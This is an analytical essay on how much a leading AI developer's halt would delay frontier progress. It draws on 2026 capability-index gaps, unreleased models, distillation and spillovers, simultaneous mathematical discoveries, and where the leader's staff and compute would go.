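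GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model has held it for about seven weeks.

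However, seven weeks is how long a single model leads, and a company deciding whether to hold back may have led for longer with several models. By Epoch's scores, only nine of the 17 changes in first place were from one developer to another. In the other eight, a developer's new model replaced its own earlier one. OpenAI held first place from April to November 2025 with four successive models, and again from December 2025 to June 2026 with four more. By releasing new models, a company can stay in first place for half a year without ever being more than a few months ahead.

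### The gaps in 2026

On the same set of index scores, each developer's best model released by mid-August 2026 compared as follows.

| Developer | Best released model | ECI | Months behind, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
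| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

With r = 1, Anthropic could have delayed the frontier by about three weeks if it had stopped alone that August, and OpenAI could not have delayed it at all. If both had stopped, the delay would have been more than four months, because the next company was that far behind. This is a good argument for coordination, even though one company stopping alone can sometimes matter too. For most of 2025, OpenAI was well ahead, and by the same arithmetic it could have delayed the frontier by months on its own.

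By October the order had changed. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). No developer had a lead, and Google was about two and a half months behind. In November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), five points above October's top score, or about four months of progress at the long-run speed. OpenAI soon followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, lists these two models at the top of the index, so if Fable 5.2 was still first, its lead was four months at most.

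The lead may have been much shorter. Epoch noted that 174 was above the earlier trend, and *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that evaluators saw a doubling in Anthropic's pace. If the leader gains 28 points a year, five points is only about two months of its progress. But a runner-up that had stayed at the old speed would now be moving at half the leader's pace. With r = 0.5, a three-month lead over a 24-month distance gives a delay of 30 months, so a company that is only slightly ahead but much faster than everyone else is far from replaceable.

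Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measures capability more simply. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on a fixed set of benchmarks. In the June 2026 version, the largest weight, 20%, went to a test in which AI judges compare pieces of professional work, with human performance as the baseline. Another 16% went to command-line tasks and 12% to a collection of very hard academic questions.

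The gap at the top of this index has varied. In January OpenAI had 50 points, Anthropic 49 and Google 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. In June Anthropic was nearly five points ahead of every other developer. On September 3 Claude Fable 5.1 was still five points ahead of the new GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Later that month Artificial Analysis erased that lead by changing the index. It replaced the command-line test with a harder version and added a test of automating office workflows, which left the same two models tied at 53.

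Points on this index have no standard conversion into months, but the gap can be estimated from release dates. In the revised September ranking, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had 48 points, two fewer than Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Meta was therefore about three months behind Anthropic, or somewhat more.

All of this agrees quite well with Amodei's estimate, which Lotz quotes, that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Among the leading two or three, the median time to match a record is roughly a few months. Meta and SpaceXAI were further back, by five or six months, on the ECI in August. Amodei also knows about Anthropic's unreleased models, which the public scores leave out, though he presumably knows much less about his rivals'.

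### Models that the public cannot see

All these measurements depend on models that outsiders can test. Leaving out internal models may put the wrong company in first place.

In March 2026, OpenAI had the best released model, GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6 on the ECI. Anthropic's best released model scored 155.0, which put it about three months behind. But some of Anthropic's research staff were already working with Mythos, and the first public model of that class, Fable 5, came out in June. If Mythos in March was about as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic was then more than three months ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI may also have had a better model in-house. Mantell and Stewart report scores on the cybersecurity version of the ECI for two models, both from April: 165 for Mythos Preview and 162 for GPT-5.5.

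The bias is easy to write down. Suppose the leader takes a months to release a finished model and the runner-up takes b months. The public sees the leader reach a given level a months late and sees the runner-up reach it b months late, so

true lead = measured lead + a − b.

If all developers hold models back for equally long, the errors cancel. If the leader holds a model for three months, roughly as Anthropic did with Mythos, and the runner-up holds one for two weeks, then a measured lead of one month is really a lead of three and a half. If the runner-up holds its models longer, the measured lead is too long. A developer that withholds its best models for safety reasons will therefore seem less far ahead than it is, and outsiders will underestimate how much the frontier would be delayed if it stopped.

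Public scores also jump with each release, so the measured gap depends on the date. Google's best public score rose from 157 in early September to 166 by mid-October. Measured against GPT-6 Astra's 169, Google went from about ten months behind to less than three in about six weeks. It cannot have done all that work in six weeks, so much of the earlier gap must have reflected work that was under way but not yet public. Partners had Gemini 4 Argon by September 30, two weeks before the public did, and Google's own staff must have had it for longer.

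Outsiders occasionally learn about other unreleased models. In early November, Linford reported that an outside research system had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. Such reports show that the public frontier is behind the real one, but no one can work out from a single proof how many months behind it is.

### Uneven skills and flattering tests

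Even if we could see every model, there might be no single lead to measure. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the ECI but trailed it on Artificial Analysis's index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the result down by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Which company led therefore depends on which skill matters. For someone worried about AI that builds its own successors, software engineering is probably more relevant than mathematics.

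By the next month, Epoch listed the same two models at 169 and 166 overall. The gap had grown by a point, and both scores had risen by two or three points without either model changing, probably because Epoch recalculates the whole scale when it adds results or revises its method. Differences between scores from different months are therefore unreliable.

In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new set of 206 tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but judged it bad at software engineering. They drew the tasks from fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, biology, cybersecurity and AI research. That choice is defensible, but someone with other priorities would choose other tasks and might get a different leader.

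The set-up around a model can affect its benchmark score more than the choice of model does. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's system, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Comparisons between companies are therefore reliable only to the extent that each model is given an equally suitable set-up.

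Developers can also train a model towards the tests, deliberately or not, so that it scores better than it performs elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that this is more likely for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger one. Companies that catch up this way will seem closer to the leader than they are, so the true g in the formula would be larger than the measured one, especially for followers with little compute of their own.

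One check is to give models real work. In October Epoch gave six models 11 tasks that resembled its own staff's work, with roughly the information a new employee would get and one attempt at each. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra performed about equally well, and no model reliably met Epoch's standard. Hong repeated the test in November with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither met the standard for an employee. The target in the formula might be the level of capability at which models pass such a test, but we can't determine exactly where that level is from the index.

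### The delay with measured leads

The measured leads range from zero, in October 2026, to about seven months, and most are between one and four months. If the runner-up keeps up the leader's old pace, the delay equals the lead. The table shows the delay at other paces, for a target 24 months away.

| Lead | Delay at r = 0.8 | Delay at r = 1 | Delay at r = 1.1 | Pace at which the delay is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
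| 0 months | 6 | 0 | −2.2 | 1 |
| 1 month | 7.25 | 1 | −1.3 | 1.04 |
| 4 months | 11 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| 7 months | 14.75 | 7 | 4.2 | 1.29 |

For the common leads of one to four months, arrival ranges from about a month early to 11 months late. Most of that spread comes from r, the runner-up's pace. Moving from a one-month to a four-month lead adds three or four months, while moving from r = 1.1 to r = 0.8 adds more than eight. Correcting for unreleased models could lengthen or shorten the lead by two or three months, but this would still matter less than r.

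Past scores give only a rough estimate of r, even for periods when nobody stops. OpenAI's best score rose by about 14 points a year between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Anthropic's rose by 12.7 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in late May 2026. If the endpoint is instead Fable 5, which followed 12 days later, the figure is 16. Anthropic's pace was therefore either 0.9 or 1.14 times OpenAI's, depending on which model is the endpoint. With a three-month lead and a target two years away, 0.9 gives a delay of six months and 1.14 gives none.

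A difference in pace has less time to build up when the target is nearer. If the target is six months away, leads of one to four months give delays of about two weeks to six and a half months across the same range of r, and the target is never reached early.

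## How much do followers depend on the leader's discoveries?

If the leader stops, the runner-up's pace depends partly on how much it had been learning from the leader. A runner-up that worked everything out for itself would continue at its old pace, but one that spent much of its time reproducing the leader's latest work would slow down once there was nothing new to reproduce. Losing the leader would then delay progress at the frontier by more than the length of its lead.

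Rivals have typically matched each new record within three or four months, but this short lead doesn't show whether the leader is replaceable. It nearly is if rivals are pursuing the same research in parallel, but if they catch up by copying, the leader's departure would deprive them of the work they copy.

Suppose the leader stops when it is three months ahead and 24 months from some target. The runner-up has been keeping pace, but a fifth of its progress comes from the leader's new work. It can still copy what the leader has already done, so it reaches the leader's stopping point after three months. It then moves at 80% of its old pace, so the remaining 24 months of work take 30. It reaches the target nine months later than the leader would have, a delay three times as long as the lead. The delay would be a little under six months if only a tenth of the runner-up's progress came from the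 leader's new work, and 27 months if half did.

### How knowledge reaches the followers

Economists use the word *spillover* for knowledge that one firm produces and others use without paying its full cost. Publication is the most open kind. In 2017 Google researchers published the *transformer*, the network design behind almost all large language models. Arbel and Tokson recount how OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Some companies publish whole models. DeepSeek built small versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and Meta then reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

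Followers can learn from a secretive leader too. Researchers gossip, and they take what they know with them when they change jobs. Engineers can reconstruct a method from a partial description. Even when a leader releases a product without describing how it works, rivals learn that it can be built, and so where to invest. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister showed it was possible.

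Distillation requires no knowledge of how the leader built its model, only access to the model's answers.

A leader can close some of these channels without slowing its own research. If it stops publishing and keeps its best model in-house, followers lose access to its methods and that model's outputs, but they still know that what it has already demonstrated is possible. If it pauses research but keeps selling its existing models, followers can still distill those models, so they lose little until they catch up.

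### AlphaFold 2 and o1

The best-documented reconstruction is of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. The team knew the broad design, including that the system went from related protein sequences to a finished structure in one process, but it did not know the exact architecture or the training methods. DeepMind and the team both published their papers on July 15, 2021.

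The academic system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of structural accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute as training AlphaFold 2. Outsiders therefore needed only a few hints to close most of the gap. But the replaceability claim depends on how long the same people would have needed if AlphaFold 2 had never existed, which this episode can't show.

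OpenAI's o1 raises the same problem. Researchers had long speculated that reasoning models would do better than ordinary ones. According to Arbel and Tokson, the release of o1 in September 2024 showed that the idea worked at scale, even though OpenAI revealed little about its methods. Competitors then pursued a goal they knew was achievable. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and several other companies followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took roughly a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

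Epoch AI also repeats a word-of-mouth story that Anthropic had its own version of a reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If that is true, Anthropic must have had most of the pieces already, and it would have depended on OpenAI only to learn that the idea deserved a large budget. Without o1, Anthropic might have reached that conclusion a month later or two years later, and the speed of its copying is almost no evidence either way.

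The four months are also an underestimate of the real gap, since OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

### Can copying make up for a tenth of the compute?

In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI asks whether companies with about a tenth of the frontier's compute can keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI's advantage was larger still. A company with so much less compute has to get more out of each unit, using methods that help it more than they help its rivals, because the gap stays tenfold if both sides become twice as efficient.

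A poorer company seems unlikely to out-invent richer ones. DeepSeek has produced important original methods, and a shortage of compute does push researchers towards efficiency. But testing new ideas also takes compute, and AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. The scaling laws and the reasoning models both came from companies with plenty of it. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

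Reproducing other companies' inventions helps followers, but not by a factor of ten. Even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy the results. The richer companies also learn from the poorer ones by reading their papers and hiring their staff.

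Distillation is more promising, because it helps developers who are behind. DeepSeek trained several small models on R1's outputs, and Epoch AI compared the results with what ordinary training would have needed. Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several on a test of graduate-level science, and by a factor of a hundred or more on competition mathematics. The large difference suggests that some of the gain is narrow, so Epoch AI also looked for cases covering a broader range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, using a process that included distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they come from, yet people shown answers from both preferred GPT-5 to its mini version only about 56% of the time.

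None of these cases measures compute savings directly, but Epoch AI used them to make a weak guess that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, even across a broad range of skills.

Smaller distilled models retain less of the original's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distillation alone probably can't produce a strong reasoning model. As the researcher Nathan Lambert points out, that usually takes a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error.

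Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably cannot compete at the frontier, even with all three approaches combined. It does not rule out the possibility, especially if someone finds another breakthrough as large as reasoning models, and says that its opinion rests on limited evidence.

### What Anthropic says others took

In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. According to Anthropic's figures, cited by Arbel and Tokson, the three companies obtained more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax allegedly obtained at least 10 million of these. If each exchange averaged about 10,000 *tokens* (word fragments), as Lambert assumes, MiniMax's 10 million would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into its smaller models.

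Lambert thinks this much data could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. But the number of exchanges shows how much text a company collected and is only weak evidence of how much its models improved. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because the accusation supports its case for protecting the American lead.

Other evidence comes from the models' outputs. DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. Epoch AI describes a method that compares the words and phrases each model overuses, and the results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight this evidence deserves. If DeepSeek did switch, it depended on having some strong model to learn from, but could replace one with another. If a single leader stopped, a company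 like DeepSeek would then lose only the difference between learning from the best model and learning from the second best.

The heaviest users of distillation, such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, are also not usually in second place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have large amounts of compute and can generate their own training data. They are more likely to take ideas, staff and the knowledge that something works from one another. Evidence about distillation is therefore of little use for estimating the delay if one of the three stopped, but much more useful if all of them did.

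Followers' dependence on the leader also bears on Amodei's argument that authoritarian states would carry on if the democracies stopped. *America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, notes that some people who warn of China overtaking the United States also say that Chinese models owe their progress to American ones. If Chinese developers can only follow, a slowdown by American companies would slow them too, even without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation, and that Chinese researchers invented several techniques now central to American models. It seems safer to make the weaker argument that followers might carry on past the point where the Americans stopped, but more slowly than when they were catching up.

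### How large are spillovers in other industries?

Economists have measured spillovers for decades, although not in AI. In 2013 Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen published a study of American companies over about two decades that tried to separate two effects of a rival's research. A firm can learn from the research if it works on similar technology, but it can lose customers if it sells similar products. The economists used patents to judge how close two firms were in technology, and sales to judge how close they were in the market. The learning effect was larger, and they estimated that the returns to society from a firm's research were at least twice the returns to the firm.

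Epoch AI cites a comparable estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that spillovers are real but too small to offset a tenfold gap in compute.

Market value is a poor measure of technical progress, and averages over ordinary firms may not apply to an industry in which a few hundred people know how to do the most valuable work. Still, the estimate gives a reason to doubt extreme views, since firms do gain from their neighbours' research but most would survive without it.

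### Independent discovery

If two companies make the same discovery without contact, neither needed the other to make it. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. He thought people undercount repeated discoveries because scientists who learn that someone else has already made theirs often drop the work without publishing it.

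Independent discoveries of the same thing can be decades apart. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Merton's pattern therefore supports the claim that a discovery will come eventually, but not a prediction of when.

Merton also answered critics who thought his view left no room for genius. By his count, Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and it took many other people to make the same discoveries between them. A leading AI company could be in a similar position, where rivals would soon have made any one of its discoveries but would have taken much longer to make all of them.

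#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the same famous conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, within days of each other. The hypothesis is about *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all be true at once. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some constant c greater than zero, every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least about 2^(cn) steps. The models at each company found an algorithm that is faster than this. Much of what computer scientists believed about the difficulty of other problems had rested on the hypothesis.

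OpenAI dated its manuscript October 25 and announced the result the next day in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's paper came out later. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the same order in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) but doesn't discuss whether either company knew of the other's work.

The main evidence is a short statement attached to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Anthropic says there that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input, and that OpenAI's model worked "independently and concurrently". If the date is right, Anthropic's model had its algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so it cannot have learned from the announcement. However, this is Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic doesn't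 explain why someone gave the model this problem that month.

Judging by these dates, losing either company would have delayed the result very little. Anthropic already had the algorithm, and OpenAI would have made its announcement on the same day without Anthropic.

The result then spread quickly among human researchers. By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, though nobody had found one in the previous 27 years.

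#### More coincidences, of different kinds

According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), it happened again four weeks later, on November 23, when Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. Valiant conjectured that no efficient arithmetic circuit can compute the *permanent*, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers, although one can compute its close relative, the determinant. Since the late 1970s, theorists had regarded proving this as a warm-up for the more famous P versus NP problem.

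Anthropic's proof shows that the logarithm of the circuit's size must grow at least as fast as (log n)^(4/3), while OpenAI's gives a slightly weaker bound, with exponent 5/4. If OpenAI had copied Anthropic's proof on the day of release, it would have had no obvious reason to end up with a weaker result, so it had probably found its own proof earlier and hurried to publish.

In a case from July, a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers in the University of California system separately proved the same result in cryptography, as Hall reported in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*. The proofs were less independent than they looked, because both teams had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, though in different ways. The result would have come just as soon with only one of the teams, but without the model they might not have found either proof.

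Rumour played a part in the race over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent almost a year on the problem and had a breakthrough on August 15. According to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's account, they then learned that OpenAI had heard a rumour that Anthropic had solved "a major open problem". They contacted OpenAI and found out that a team there was using a similar approach on a related problem and had sent its first prompt only days before. Live Science reported in September that OpenAI denies having seen their work. Even if it didn't see the work, OpenAI may have learned where to look from the rumour alone.

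These cases are good evidence that the leading companies' internal models were about equally capable in the autumn of 2026. People had failed to solve the problems for decades, and then two companies solved them almost at once, which suggests that what had been missing was a sufficiently capable model. The cases are weaker evidence about how the companies came to have such models. OpenAI and Anthropic may have reached the same level independently, or by learning from each other for years. If they learned from each other and one stopped, the other would keep its current abilities but improve more slowly.

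### Would anyone else have scaled up language models?

From 2018 onwards, OpenAI trained a series of language models, each far bigger than the one before, when many academics doubted that size would achieve much. This was more a decision than a discovery. People who follow the field disagree most about what would have happened without it, and their answers are informed guesses.

On one view, someone else might have needed years or even decades to make the leader's discoveries. Research follows fashion, as the long neglect of neural networks shows, and many researchers would happily have kept building small specialised systems. Money and hardware follow fashion too. Developers have to build a huge cluster of chips to learn how to run one, and chipmakers redesign their products only when there are customers for them. Alec Radford led the work on the first GPT model, and some people doubt that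 anyone else would have done the same thing a month later if he had chosen another project.

But if the recipe is simple, as Amodei believes, followers may depend less on the leader's discoveries, and some history supports this. In 2017, researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published evidence that the errors of language models and other networks fall predictably as the training data grows. That was more than two years before OpenAI published its better-known scaling laws, so the regularity was a multiple discovery in Merton's sense. But Baidu did not go on to build a model like GPT-3, and willingness to bet on the finding was much rarer than access to it.

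This part of the dispute matters little to what would happen if OpenAI stopped now, because everyone has seen that scaling works and investors have already paid for the chips. A company can be irreplaceable when it takes a risk that others think foolish, but once the risk succeeds, others are willing to follow and can take its place.

People also disagree about how much time the field would lose if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all disappeared. One guess is a year or two, until others took their place. Another is five to ten years, because the remaining companies either follow the top three or pursue dead ends. Both guesses date from before the summer of 2026, when the best model from outside the three was only about four and a half months behind.

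If the remaining companies start from that gap and the target is 24 months away, a delay of one to two years means they would move at about 60% to 80% of the leader's old pace. A delay of five years means they would move at about a third of it. The shorter guess seems compatible with what Epoch AI found about distillation and copying. The longer guess is right only if followers owe most of their progress to three companies. That is hard to reconcile with the original methods DeepSeek and others have produced, though followers might depend that heavily on the three companies for the next idea as important as reasoning models.

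### What would separate the views

*America First* proposes measuring the share of each new model's abilities that comes from the public abilities of American models. The same method would work for any leader and follower. Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, has roughly estimated this share for Moonshot's Kimi K3. A developer could get a better estimate by training two versions of a small model, one with the leader's outputs in its data and one without, and comparing them. Followers have little reason to publish such a test, since it would show either that they had copied or that their rivals' accusations had been worth checking.

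Start dates would help show how much followers relied on the leader's ideas, as they did in the Navier–Stokes dispute, where Buckmaster's main question to OpenAI was when it had sent its first prompt. If internal records showed that Google and Anthropic had committed large budgets to reasoning models before September 2024, o1 sped them up very little. If they committed the money in October, OpenAI's demonstration contributed a lot to that decision.

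A third test is whether followers keep up if the gap in compute widens. Epoch AI guesses that the gap in total compute between American and Chinese companies has not changed much, and finds that open models have stayed a roughly constant distance behind the frontier. Both could be true whether followers copy or do their own research. But American companies are now building data centres on a scale that Chinese companies may be unable to match, because they are short of advanced chips. If followers keep up despite a wider gap, copying must help them more than Epoch AI supposes.

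Anthropic's handling of Mythos was a small natural experiment. From April to June 2026, rivals knew roughly what the model could do, but almost none of them could query it for outputs. If followers that rely on distillation made slower progress with the models they trained in those months than with those they trained after Fable 5 gave the public a model of the same class, the difference would roughly measure how much they take from the leader's released models. A training run can take three months, so an effect over only two months would have to be large for anyone to see it.

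## Where would the leader's staff, compute and customers go?

When the leader stops, the runner-up loses a source of ideas but may gain the leader's researchers, chips and customers. How much it gains depends on how the leader stops. A company that dissolves makes all of these available to rivals, while one that cancels its next model but keeps its staff and data centres gives rivals very little.

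Whether the leader's staff and chips go to the runner-up can change the delay by more than the length of the lead. Suppose again that the leader is three months ahead and 24 months from a target, and that a tenth of the runner-up's progress had come from the leader's new work. If the leader stops but keeps everything, the delay is a little under six months. Suppose instead that the leader dissolves, and its former staff and chips make the runner-up 20% faster. The runner-up catches up in two and a half months and then moves at 1.08 times its old pace (0.9 × 1.2), so it reaches the target about three weeks later than the leader would have. If it became 30% faster, it would arrive more than a month earlier than the leader would have.

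| What the leader does | Staff | Compute | Customers | Gain in the runner-up's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolves | Free to join rivals | Goes back to its owners or to buyers | Move to rivals | Largest |
| Stops building new models but sells its old ones | Some leave | The leader gives up what it no longer needs | Stay until rivals offer something better | Small at first, then growing |
| Moves its researchers and chips to safety work | Most stay | The leader keeps using it | Stay until rivals offer something better | Small |
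| Delays one training run | Stay | The leader uses it for other work | Stay | Close to none |

The second and third cases may not last. As rivals' models improve, customers leave, and the company has less money to pay for staff and data centres that bring in no revenue. If the pause is long enough, the company could slowly dissolve.

### Staff who left, and staff who nearly did

AI researchers can change employers quickly. California, where most of the big American developers are based, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Researchers take their knowledge with them, so a wave of departures can reduce the leader's existing advantage over the runner-up as well as speed up the runner-up's progress.

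Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research. Anthropic released its first Claude model in 2023 and overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, about three years after its founding. OpenAI led for much of that time without them. But researchers who joined an established rival today wouldn't have to raise money and find chips from nothing, as Anthropic's founders did.

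In November 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model in the world. That month, the company's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's compute and had rights to use its models, so most of the company could have carried on under another name. If the board had not taken Altman back, OpenAI might have all but disappeared, with the disruption delaying progress at the frontier by perhaps a few months. A board that ordered a pause against its staff's wishes could likewise break up the company by accident.

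Many of the most important people at xAI, now SpaceXAI, left. Eight of them were co-founders, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). By mid-May 2026 the pretraining team had fewer than five people, down from more than 20 a year earlier. The company had nearly matched OpenAI's o3 in the summer of 2025, but a year later it was more than five months behind the leader. The departures probably contributed, but the company also deleted important training data by mistake and had trouble with one of its data centres.

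A leader that moves its researchers to different work may lose some of them. The newsletter Turing Post describes how Google moved John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, to a team that was trying to catch up in AI coding. Within months Jumper left for Anthropic and took two AlphaFold colleagues with him. Google reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors to work on Gemini, and nearly a quarter have left the company. A leader that moved its staff to safety research and lost a similar share would keep most of them, but it might lose the ones its rivals most wanted.

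Nobody has measured how many departures would slow the field. One person, who claims no special knowledge, guesses that progress at the big American companies would halve if 25 to 1,000 of their best people stopped work. That is about 0.1% to 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The guess is also about people who leave the field altogether, while those who only change employers take their skills to a rival.

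### When a leading scientist dies

Academic science provides better evidence about what happens when a leading figure disappears. The economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues studied eminent life scientists who died while still active. The timing of a death is mostly unrelated to how promising the field is, so the researchers could compare the affected scientists and fields with similar ones that had lost nobody.

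In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the collaborators of 112 such scientists. After a star died, the collaborators' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The loss was greatest for those who worked on subjects closest to the star's, which suggests that the star's ideas had mattered more to them than any practical help.

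A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, followed the fields of 452 star scientists who died. After a star's death, the star's collaborators published much less in the field, but people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The economists think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star's leadership of the field.

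Suppose the leader was three months ahead on work that would have taken it 24 months. If losing the leader slowed the runner-up by 5% to 8%, as a star scientist's death slowed collaborators, the delay would be about four and a half to five and a half months, somewhat longer than the lead. However, an AI company has thousands of staff and a large share of the world's best chips, so its disappearance would be a much bigger loss than one scientist's death. Outsiders also may not increase their work as they did after a star's death. A star can discourage newcomers through influence over grants and journals, but OpenAI and Google already compete with Anthropic as hard as they can.

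The studies also use paper counts, but papers in a new direction do not necessarily help a field reach an existing goal sooner. Death permanently removes a scientist's skills from the field, so the comparison better fits a leader whose researchers all retire than one whose researchers join its rivals.

### Who would get the chips?

Chips that a leader gave up would probably not sit idle for long, because other developers want more than they can get. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic scrambling for capacity after unexpected demand for its coding and office products. The software developer Martin Alderson wrote in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) that the shortage also affected customers, as Anthropic had begun to count usage more heavily against subscribers' limits during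 the busiest six hours of the day.

In 2026, a struggling developer's computing capacity went to two of its rivals. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, had technical trouble linking its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to its other sites, as Constantin reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). The building's mix of chip types also made it hard to train Grok there. xAI moved the work to Colossus 2, and in May SpaceX agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. In June it agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips to Google for $920 million a month.

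The handovers were quick compared with building new capacity. *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthropic paid a reduced rate in May and June while the capacity came into service. Google's full rate was to start in October, four months after it signed. A rival could therefore have a leader's former chips working within about two to four months of a deal. If the runner-up in the example above had needed three months to benefit from the dissolution, the delay would have been about five weeks instead of three.

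Contracts can delay the move of compute to rivals. In May, Elon Musk described SpaceX's deal with Anthropic as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side. By October the companies had changed the terms. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one and March 2027 on the other, so the earliest the agreements could end is early April and the end of May, respectively. If Anthropic had stopped in December 2026 but kept paying, it could have kept those chips from its rivals until the spring. But SpaceX could have offered to release Anthropic early and rented the chips to someone else.

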